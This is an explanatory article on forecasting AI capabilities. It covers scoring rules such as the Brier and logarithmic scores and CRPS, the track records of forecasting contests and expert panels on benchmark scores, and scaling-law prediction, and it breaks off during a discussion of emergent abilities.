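# How far AI capabilities can be forecast, and why the details resist prediction

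## Forecasts of AI capability and how they are scored

AI capability forecasting means predicting what AI systems will be able to do, and by when. AI companies, governments and research groups use these forecasts to plan safety measures, laws and spending. A forecast can cover a single test score or a whole scenario, which is a connected story of future events made up of many separate claims. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes statistical forecasting, in which people fit a model to past data and extend it, from judgmental forecasting, in which they weigh news and experience and then name a probability.

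Most of the tools for judging forecasts come from meteorology, where a forecaster learns the next day whether it rained. AI forecasters often wait years for outcomes and then get only a handful, which causes much of the difficulty in judging their forecasts.

### What people forecast

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score AI models, usually by the percentage solved. Benchmarks become saturated when the best models score so high that the results no longer distinguish between them. A milestone is a first achievement with a date, such as the first gold-medal score by an AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

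The time horizon measures ability in human working time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced it at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They timed skilled professionals on software tasks and ran AI models on the same tasks, 170 in all. One task asks for a Python script that converts data from one format to another, where the programmer has to infer the conversion rules from examples. Its length is 56 minutes. For each model they then fitted a curve:

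P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, β sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability is 0.5, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. For o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, h was about 110 minutes. The 80% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time, was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon.

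A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours; agents typically finish several times faster. Success also varies among tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the jump from 3 to 30 minutes much easier than the jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Long horizons are also hard to measure with this method, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, describe measurement as increasingly difficult.

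With these measures people ask three kinds of question, which fail in different ways.

- A level question asks for a number at a fixed date. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay from 2026, contains a forecast of this kind: by the end of the year, AI agents would very probably no longer fail half the time at 24-hour tasks.
- A date question asks when something will first happen, often as a yes-or-no question with a deadline. Traders on a prediction market, where people buy contracts that pay out if an event occurs, bet on whether the model Grok 4 would come out before the end of 2025.
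- A detail question asks who, by what method or in what order. ForecastBench, a running test of forecasting ability, included a question on whether people would widely attribute an infrastructure disaster costing over $1 billion in a G20 country to an AI cyberattack before 2025.

Where there is a trend, questions about level and questions about date can be converted into each other. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, roughly the pace that Kwa and colleagues measured for 2019 to 2025, a level forecast that is too low by a factor of four is equivalent to a date forecast that is 14 months late. Questions about details can't be converted this way. The cyberattack question, for example, requires a disaster, a financial cost, a cause and a public verdict all at once, and no trend curve predicts that combination.

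For all of these forecasts, the forecast distance is how far ahead the forecast extends, and the resolution is the ruling on how the question came out. The resolution can be contentious because somebody has to decide what a phrase like "widely attribute" means.

### Scoring a probability

A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Calibration alone can be easy to achieve. If a fifth of the questions in a set resolve "yes", someone who answers 20% to all of them is calibrated but hasn't separated the likely events from the unlikely ones. Good forecasts are also sharp, meaning they give probabilities near 0 or 1, or narrow ranges. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) sets the goal as maximum sharpness subject to calibration. The calibration condition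 is needed because anyone can make sharp forecasts by being certain about everything.

A score that covers both goes back to Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, written at the US Weather Bureau. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

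Lower Brier scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Alur and colleagues give scores for 498 ForecastBench questions on politics, economics, technology and other subjects. The median forecast of superforecasters, people with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments, scored 0.111. The general public's median forecast scored 0.145.

The main alternative is the logarithmic score, minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

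Logarithmic score = −ln p if the event happens, −ln(1 − p) if it does not

Suppose Ana gives a 10% chance that an AI model will score above 90% on a hard benchmark by June, and Ben gives a 40% chance.

| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, it doesn't | Logarithmic, event happens | Logarithmic, it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 2.30 | 0.11 |
| Ben, 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.92 | 0.51 |

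The model passes, so Ana scores 0.81 and Ben 0.36. Ben's lower, and therefore better, score doesn't show that he understands AI better. If they gave the same two probabilities to ten such events and exactly one happened, Ana would average 0.09 and Ben 0.18. Ben's average Brier score is better than Ana's only if more than a quarter of such events happen, and a single event can't show whether they do.

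Both scores are proper, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they really believe. For the Brier score this takes one line of algebra. If the event has probability q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

which is smallest at p = q. Compare the plain gap between p and the outcome, without the square. Someone who believes 70% would expect a gap of 0.42 by saying so and only 0.30 by claiming 100%, so that scoring method would reward exaggeration.

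The logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. Suppose an event happens after one forecaster gave it 1% and another 0.1%. Their Brier scores are almost the same, 0.980 and 0.998, while their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 6.9. A forecaster who said 0% gets an infinite logarithmic penalty. The choice of score can therefore change which forecaster ranks higher. If 24% of events like those in the table happen, Ana has the better Brier score on average and Ben the better logarithmic score. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, treat such disagreements between imperfect forecasters as unavoidable, so whoever runs a comparison has to choose a score that suits its purpose. The forecasting site Metaculus uses the logarithmic score, and its rival Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score.

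### Scoring a range of dates or levels

"The median forecast is 2030" is the usual form in which date forecasts reach the public, and it leaves out most of what one would want to know. A full forecast spreads probability over every possible date. Write F(x) for the probability that the milestone arrives by date x, and y for the date on which it does arrive. The standard score is then the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

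CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

The term 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if the milestone has arrived by x and 0 otherwise. The expression under the integral is therefore a Brier score for the question "will it have happened by x?", and the CRPS adds up these scores over all x. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) gives the same interpretation. For dates, the score is in years. If a forecaster names one date with certainty, the score is the distance between that date and the true one.

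Suppose Ana and Ben both forecast a milestone with a median date of the start of 2030. Ana spreads her probability evenly from the start of 2029 to the start of 2031, and Ben spreads his evenly from the start of 2024 to the start of 2036. If the milestone arrives at the start of 2027, Ana's CRPS is 2.67 years and Ben's is 1.75. If it arrives at the start of 2030, Ana's is 0.17 and Ben's is 1.00. A lower score is better, so the CRPS rewards Ana's narrow range when it is right and penalizes it when it is wrong. Somebody preparing for the event would also want to know that Ben gave a 25% chance to arrival by the start of 2027 and Ana gave none, which their shared median doesn't show.

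### Baselines and skill

A raw score means little until one knows how hard the questions were. If only 5% of the events in a set happen, answering 5% every time earns a Brier score of 0.0475, which looks superb beside the superforecasters' 0.111 and takes no insight whatever. A naive baseline is a mechanical forecast of this sort, such as "no change" or "the trend continues", that a forecaster should beat. Skill is the improvement over it:

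Skill = 1 − (forecaster's score / baseline's score)

A skill score of 0 means the forecasts were no better than the baseline, and 1 means they were perfect. The choice of baseline can affect the score more than the forecasts do. The superforecasters' Brier score of 0.111 gives a skill score of 0.56 against a baseline of always saying 50%, but 0.24 against the general public's forecasts.

Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) argue in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* that predictions must be compared with the most relevant baseline. They cite a published claim to predict viral tweets "with high accuracy" on a task where a naive baseline also did extremely well. Alur and colleagues found something similar among AI forecasters. On questions from prediction markets, the earlier system with the best overall record had a Brier score of 0.109, although its instructions included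 the current market price. The price alone scored 0.096, so the system would have done better by repeating it.

For AI progress, a forecast of "no change" is usually too easy to beat. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, that forecast is off by a factor of four after 14 months, and nearly anyone who expects progress will do better. A forecast that the trend will continue is a more useful baseline. *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules* (2019) notes that skill scores, which measure improvement over a baseline, are in general improper even when the underlying score is proper. Organisers who want honest answers should therefore rank forecasters by the underlying score. According to the research group Epoch AI, ForecastBench reports results as a difficulty-adjusted Brier Index, on which 100% is perfect and 50% corresponds to an uninformed guess.

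### Why a few resolved questions prove little

When forecasters are scored on only a few events, chance largely determines who scores better. Suppose each event in a series has a true probability of 60%. Ana forecasts 60%, which is the best possible forecast, and Ben forecasts 80%. Ben will still get the better Brier score on a single event 60% of the time. Over ten independent events, he will do so 17% of the time, and it takes about a hundred events to bring his chance below 2%.

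The word "independent" carries the weight here, and AI questions are rarely independent. When models improve, they tend to improve on many benchmarks at once, so a forecaster who misjudges the general pace will miss on all of them in the same direction. If n errors have the same variance and every pair of them has correlation r, their average is as noisy as the average of a smaller number of independent errors:

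Effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With ten questions and a correlation of 0.8, this gives 10/8.2, or the equivalent of about 1.2 independent questions. Adding more questions with the same correlation barely helps, because the formula levels off at 1/r, which is 1.25 here.

| Correlation between errors | 10 questions are worth | 100 questions are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
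| 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The correlation of 0.8 is better taken as an illustration than as a measurement, because the formula needs correlations between forecast errors, and the published figures describe correlations between scores. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found an average correlation of 0.82 between scores on eight benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covers 156 models and ten benchmarks, and reports that a single common factor accounts for 75% of the variation in scores. *One Capability or Many* (2026) reports 79.4% for recent leading models. Scores move together partly because later models are better at everything, which any sensible forecaster already expects. Krakauer also found a weaker average correlation of 0.43 among models released since September 2024, though that sample had only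 four models. Even at a correlation of 0.2, a hundred questions carry only about as much information as five independent ones.

Dependence has other sources too. One of Alur and colleagues' test sets has 1,610 questions, but they come from 322 markets, each used at five dates, and the five questions from each market share one outcome. Kwa and colleagues point out that errors in measured time horizons are highly correlated between models, because a batch of tasks that happens to be easy raises every model's result. They therefore trust the slope of their trend more than any single model's horizon.

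Scoring date questions early makes forecasters who expected slow progress look worse than they should. A question such as "will this happen before 2050?" resolves as soon as the event occurs, but otherwise stays open until 2050. After three years, the only resolved questions will be those where the event happened early. Asking whether the event will have happened by the end of each year lets the "no" answers count as well. Famous hits and misses are even weaker evidence, because people choose them after the fact.

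### Error that no one could have removed

A forecast can fail because the forecaster missed something or because the outcome was uncertain even given everything known at the time. The expected Brier score separates the two. If p is the forecast probability and q is the probability that the best possible use of that knowledge would have given, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Better forecasting can reduce the first term to zero but cannot change the second.

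If q was also 10%, Ana's forecast of 10% was not a mistake, and her score of 0.81 was bad luck. If a careful reading of the evidence would have given 40%, her expected score was 0.33, of which she could have avoided 0.09 by forecasting 40%. The remaining 0.24 was unavoidable. Her actual score is 0.81 in both cases because the outcome is the same.

But nobody observes q. Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, argue that calling an error irreducible only makes sense relative to a stated body of information, and that no one can know when all the reducible error is gone. The Grok 4 market shows how reducible error depends on what the forecaster knows. On June 27, 2025, Elon Musk, whose company makes the model, announced that it would come out just after July 4, and the odds of a release within the year jumped to between 95% and 99%. People inside the company presumably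 knew the schedule earlier, so they could have removed uncertainty that an outsider on June 26 could not.

If one forecaster beats another over many independent questions with the same information, the weaker forecaster's extra error was avoidable. The error that remains in the best forecasts may be due to chance, or to something everyone overlooked, so comparing forecasters can't show that it was unavoidable.

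The wording of a question also affects how much the answer depends on chance. Yan and Rahal compare asking whether a person will have a child with asking when, and predicting someone's vote at the next election with predicting it three elections ahead. In AI, whether any model will pass a given test by a given year depends less on chance than which company's model will pass it first.

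## How forecasts of benchmark scores have turned out

Since 2021, forecasts of benchmark scores have been too low more often than too high. The largest misses were on tests of mathematics, programming and computer security. One large group of forecasters, though, came close on most of the benchmarks it predicted for 2025.

### Steinhardt's contests on MATH and MMLU

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best score any model would reach on four benchmarks by the end of June in each of the next four years. The 60 to 70 forecasters worked on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities. Of the four benchmarks, MATH consists of mathematics competition problems, and MMLU of multiple-choice exam questions from high school to professional level. Something Something v2 tests video recognition, and Adversarial CIFAR-10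 tests whether a model still recognises pictures altered to fool it.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. The forecasters had expected MATH scores to reach 52% only in June 2025. The actual MATH score of 50.3% came from Minerva, a Google model trained on mathematical text, and Google published it on the day the forecasts came due. A day earlier the record was about 7%, so the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high.

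Forecasters underestimated progress even when they were better paid. The prizes came to about $20 per person per question, which might explain careless forecasts, but Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, around $2,500 to forecast the MATH score in 2026. Minerva's score in 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

The next round went better for some forecasters. Steinhardt registered his own forecasts in July 2022, when he already knew about Minerva, and graded them in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). By June 2023 the best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, which fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his forecasts. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters again missed badly on MMLU. Their median forecast in July 2022 was 72.5%, although Steinhardt estimated that just combining two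 already published methods would give 74.2%.

He had also predicted where the gains would come from, and he got most of the sources right. He forgot that developers would also train the larger models on more data.

### The Metaculus tournament

Metaculus forecasts were much less accurate on a broader set of questions. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from the site in 2019. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed the 69 that had clear answers by June 2023. Metaculus used a version of the logarithmic score in which higher is better and a forecast that spreads probability evenly over the allowed range scores 0. The tournament forecasts averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on the site. About 30% of the tournament forecasts scored 0 or lower.

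Across all the questions, Prieto found no bias in either direction. The forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. When they were too optimistic, they tended to be far too optimistic; the result fell below their 10th percentile more often than between their 10th and 50th.

Prieto is wary of reading this as evidence that AI does surprisingly well on tests while its effects elsewhere lag behind, because some of the other questions had little to do with AI. One set was about the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations.

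### Experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, or XPT, brought superforecasters together with experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. From June to October 2022, its 169 participants made forecasts and tried to change each other's minds. The organisers later scored the 38 of its 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Their post *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI systems went on to achieve:

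| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the mathematical olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Steinhardt had noticed two years earlier that the superforecasters' MATH forecasts looked too low. In the first stage of the tournament, they gave only a 5% chance that the best score in 2024 would be above 55%. Minerva reached 50% at around the time they were answering. He suggests that the experts may have done better partly because they had heard about Minerva.

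On climate technology, both groups made the opposite mistake and overestimated progress. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but they captured 0.01 million.

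The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which brought them closer to the truth on AI and further from it on climate. This may partly explain why the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. The experts and superforecasters both did far better than a sample of the educated public.

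Individual participants didn't beat two naive baselines, "no change" and "the current trend continues". According to the Forecasting Research Institute, this was partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. "No change" would have been a poor forecast for the AI benchmarks. On MATH, it would have meant a score near 50% in 2024. The experts' median forecast was 80%, and even that was too low.

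Taking the median of all the forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that these medians were more accurate than predicting no change, but they were no more accurate than extending the trend. A median helps when some people guess too high and others too low, but it can't remove an error that most of the group shares, and most participants' forecasts for AI were too low.

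The correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100 were all close to zero. The organisers had hoped to use that accuracy to judge whose long-run views to trust. Thirty-eight questions give only a rough measure of one person's skill, so a weak link could have gone unnoticed.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The most accurate set of forecasts came from people who followed AI closely and predicted only a year ahead. The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, collected forecasts from 421 people between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) sets out the survey questions, and Epoch AI later published an analysis of the outcomes that it wrote with the survey's organisers.

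| Measure | Value shown to forecasters | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 = an expert's reference solution) | 0.60, later 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 55%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
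| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technological advance as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The FrontierMath forecast looks very accurate, but the timing of the survey helped. OpenAI announced its o3 model in December, while people were still answering, and reported a large jump on this benchmark. The median forecast from before the announcement was below 24%, and o3 had already passed it by the end of 2024. People who answered later knew about o3 and forecast much higher scores, which raised the overall median to 40%.

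For Cybench, a hacking test, the organisers gave respondents an outdated best score of 35%, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. The median respondent expected a gain of 27 points. Adding that to the correct starting score gives 72%, which is still 10 points too low. Some respondents had also expected AI companies to withhold high hacking scores for fear of closer scrutiny.

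The revenue forecast has a similar flaw. The $4.7 billion baseline included an August 2024 figure for OpenAI, and Epoch AI puts the true total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow 3.4 times, which from the correct baseline would have given about $22 billion, so the old figure accounts for roughly 40% of the error. The rest arose because revenue grew about 4.8 times in a year, which few respondents foresaw.

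Forecasts for SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, were too high. Respondents pointed out that companies were working hard on this test and that scores tend to climb quickly once they reach the middle of the range. Epoch AI considers these arguments sound and has no firm explanation for why scores stopped short of 90%.

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who finished third among the 421 forecasters, reports in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that she overestimated scores on every benchmark except FrontierMath. She had made her FrontierMath forecast a week before the o3 announcement. She underestimated revenue, forecasting about $17 billion, a little over half the actual figure. Her impression was that in earlier years she had made the opposite mistakes, underestimating benchmark scores and overestimating practical usefulness.

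Her forecasts for 2026 were again too low. In January she expected models to score about 80% on FrontierMath by the end of the year, but they had reached 94% by September. She also expected the longest 50% time horizon to be 24 hours, but by early March this already seemed clearly too conservative to her, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

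When each survey questions a different group of people, answers may change because the later group knows more or just because its members are different. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has been forecasting since June 2025. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that surveying the same people repeatedly may help researchers tell real changes of mind from noise.

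*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, including highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy specialists. Every month they answer five or six questions and explain their reasoning. Superforecasters and members of the public get the same questions. The experts spend a median of 44 minutes on each survey and earn about $167 for it, so they have more reason to take care than Steinhardt's first forecasters had.

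Three of the panel's forecasts can already be compared with results, and all three look too low.

When the panel first forecast FrontierMath scores, in summer 2025, the best score was 19%. (The AI Digest had marked its figure of 24% for o3 as an unconfirmed estimate.) For the end of 2030, the median expert forecast 75% and the median member of the public 50%. Only 23% of the experts expected a score of 90% or more by then. Yet the best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% in September 2026, little more than a year after the forecasts (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

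The second forecast was for LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. In November and December 2025, the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. Todd gives a figure of 53% by the end of 2025.

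This miss is less dramatic than it looks in percentages. A reader pointed out under the organisers' post that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2's score of 33% means it solved five. The four best models before it had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. With so few problems, one extra solution raises the score by almost seven points. Still, the experts had expected that reaching five solutions would take about five years.

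For the third forecast, made between April 20 and May 11, 2026, panelists predicted the longest 80% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The longest when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median prediction was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) records that on May 8, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The experts' and superforecasters' medians could still prove correct, but a single model had already accounted for most of the increase they expected over eight months.

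The gap between experts' and superforecasters' forecasts has narrowed since 2022. In the first LEAP surveys the two groups mostly agreed, though the superforecasters expected slightly less progress. On the time-horizon question in 2026, the superforecasters' forecasts were slightly higher than the experts'. The public's forecasts remained lower on most capability questions.

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and sits on the panel, did somewhat better than the median but was also too low on both benchmarks. In August 2025 he forecast scores of 32% on FrontierMath and 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026, and models passed the FrontierMath figure within months. His forecast of a six-hour 80% time horizon seemed on track in October. His median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies at the end of 2026 may have been too high.

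### Why the forecasts were usually too low

Underestimates were larger as well as more frequent than overestimates. In Steinhardt's first contest and the AI Digest survey, forecasts were too low by 38 points on MATH, 20 on Cybench, 13 on OSWorld and 10 on MMLU. The two clearest overestimates were 7 points on SWE-bench Verified and 4 on adversarial CIFAR-10. This is a reason to leave more room for high scores when giving a range. A fixed upward correction is harder to justify. Cotra thought her past forecasts had been too low, but her forecasts for 2025 were too high on most benchmarks, and her forecasts for 2026 were then too low.

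General caution doesn't explain the pattern, because cautious people would expect too little change everywhere. The XPT participants expected too much from climate technology, Metaculus forecasters expected too many research papers, and the AI Digest's respondents expected too much public concern. Forecasters may still have been too cautious about benchmarks in particular. Some of the AI Digest's respondents based their arguments on how hard the Cybench tasks looked and ignored how quickly scores had been rising.

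Others did look at trends but chose the wrong one. Todd says that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old and the new. The faster pace continued. He also misjudged what a steady trend looks like on a test where models still score poorly. If scores double at regular intervals, going from 10% to 20% takes no longer than going from 2% to 4%, so a benchmark can be much closer to saturation than its low scores suggest. He says his forecasts improved once he corrected both mistakes, at the end of 2025.

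This explanation fits FrontierMath well but fits MATH in 2022 badly. MATH scores had hardly changed before Minerva, and nobody could have predicted a jump from 7% to 50% from the earlier results. Forecasters could have given a jump more probability, though, because researchers had tried few methods on the benchmark.

The choice of questions can also make forecasts too low. Organisers prefer benchmarks that current models mostly fail, because a nearly solved test leaves little to forecast. They ask for the best score by any model, which can only rise and which every company has a chance to beat. A forecaster who thinks about the typical model will guess too low. However, interest in a benchmark doesn't guarantee that forecasts will be too low, as SWE-bench Verified shows.

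The studies also overlap. Steinhardt's contests and the XPT both included MATH and MMLU, and the AI Digest survey and LEAP both included FrontierMath. Errors on the same benchmark, or during the same period of rapid progress, are correlated, so the many misses may reflect only two or three independent surprises. One came in 2022 and 2023, with Minerva and GPT-4, and one or two more have come since the end of 2024.

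The results might also depend on who answers. The AI Digest found its respondents mainly through its newsletter and posts on X, and half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Those respondents were no more accurate on benchmarks than the ones who expected such machines later, so the group's success doesn't vindicate that belief. The AI Digest's respondents were also forecasting one year ahead, while LEAP's best-known miss was a five-year forecast, so the two groups' results aren't directly comparable. Murphy and colleagues reweighted LEAP's experts to match the wider population they had sampled from, and the main conclusions didn't change.

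Steinhardt, Cotra and Todd all graded themselves. They had recorded most of their numbers in advance, which limits how much they could inflate their grades, but they chose which forecasts to review and when. Steinhardt ranked himself about level with Metaculus and ahead of the XPT's experts and superforecasters, using Metaculus's latest forecasts in place of 2024 results that didn't exist yet. His finding that the experts were ahead of the superforecasters on AI held up when the organisers scored the tournament in 2025. Besides his own grades, Todd's case for widespread underestimation rests on the LEAP medians, which the panel's organisers collected and published. The FrontierMath medians were public by November 2025, ten months before models reached 94%.

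By contrast, anyone who judged forecasters only by collections of public statements would conclude that forecasters overestimate AI. *2025 in AI predictions* covers Aidan McLau's forecast of a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, during 2025. None did. It also grades as mostly false Elon Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by then. People who post bold predictions unprompted are a more extreme sample than any panel.

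## Predicting scores from computing power and past trends

Most of the forecasters in these contests relied on judgment, but two other methods are more mechanical. One traces the effects of the computing power used to train a model. This largely determines how well the model predicts text, which affects its benchmark scores, which in turn bear on how useful it is. Each of these relationships is weaker than the one before. The other method extends a curve through past scores without considering causes, and its forecast depends mostly on which period of past scores the forecaster uses.

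### From computing power to loss

Developers train a language model by having it predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. The model's loss is its average logarithmic score on this task, so a lower loss means better predictions.

A scaling law relates loss to the resources that go into training. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) uses this form:

L(C) = aC^b + c

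Here C is the computing power used for training, and a, b and c are constants that OpenAI fitted to small models. The exponent b is negative, so the first term shrinks as C grows. The constant c is the loss that no amount of computing power removes, because text is partly unpredictable. If b were −0.05, for example, each tenfold increase in computing power would leave 89% of the removable loss.

OpenAI used the formula to forecast GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its computing power. The company made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without looking at partial results, and it was very accurate. OpenAI measured the loss on its own computer code, which it had kept out of the training data.

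Loss is the most predictable link for two reasons. It is an average over a vast number of tokens, so luck on any one of them hardly matters. It also reflects progress that would not show up in a test score. If a model raises the probability of the right token from 1% to 2%, its loss on that token falls by 0.69, even though its best guess is still wrong.

The formula holds only for models trained in the same way, and people outside the company can't easily use it because they have to guess C first. OpenAI didn't publish the figure for GPT-4, and the forecasters in the Metaculus tournament had overestimated computing power.

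### From loss to benchmark scores

OpenAI also made advance predictions for HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python programming problems. It left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and extrapolated from models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. The fitted relationship was:

−mean[ln(pass rate)] = αC^(−k)

The pass rate is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed, and α and k are positive constants. With enough attempts, this measure can distinguish solving a problem once in a thousand tries from solving it once in a hundred, while an ordinary score would count both as failures. The predictions were very accurate for the group of problems that the report plots and almost as accurate for the other groups, except the easiest, on which GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

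Past trends gave the wrong prediction for GPT-4 on one task, Hindsight Neglect, which asks whether a bet was worth taking, given its odds. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that in all the worked examples the model sees first, good bets won and bad bets lost. The model then has to judge a bet where the odds and the result disagree. Larger models had been doing worse at this, probably because they picked up the misleading pattern more readily. Extending that trend would have meant predicting a still lower score for GPT-4, but it did better.

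OpenAI registered its HumanEval predictions before training finished, which makes them good evidence. But the company chose which predictions to publish, and it gives none for the exam results in the same report, such as a score in the top 10% on a simulated bar exam.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, independent researchers Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores followed a smooth function of loss on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, scores fell as loss improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, scattered widely or showed no trend.

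Small choices in the set-up could change the results. On a test of conversational questions, one of two training collections seemed better when loss was measured on web pages, and the other seemed better when it was measured on computer code. Lourie and colleagues also compared two research groups that had used ten of the same tasks. On a common-sense quiz, one group's scores rose and fell irregularly while the other's followed a smooth curve.

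The 39% figure comes from only one of these groups, so it may not hold for other models and tasks. The other group's scores on a test of yes-or-no questions showed no trend, but only because its models differed too little in loss. The trend was clearer among the first group's models, which covered a wider range of losses. Lourie and colleagues attribute the unreliability to current practice and say better methods might fix it.

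Newer methods reduce the error. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the formula with a neural network that takes as input a model's scores so far and its loss on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, its predictions of later scores were off by an average of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a conventional S-shaped scaling law. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) adds the amount of text in the prompt as an input alongside computing power, because a model's score can vary considerably with the number of worked examples it is given. Researchers developed both methods on openly available models, so they haven't shown that the methods work for a company's next and largest model.

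### Thresholds and apparent jumps

Researchers call an ability emergent if small models show no sign of it and larger ones have it. Wei and colleagues drew attention to such abilities in 2022, describing tasks on which models did no better than guessing until they reached a certain size. If abilities really appear this way, researchers can't predict them by testing small models.

Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the choice of score can create the jump. Suppose a problem has ten steps and a model must get every one right.

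| Success on each step | Success on the whole problem |
|---|---|
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
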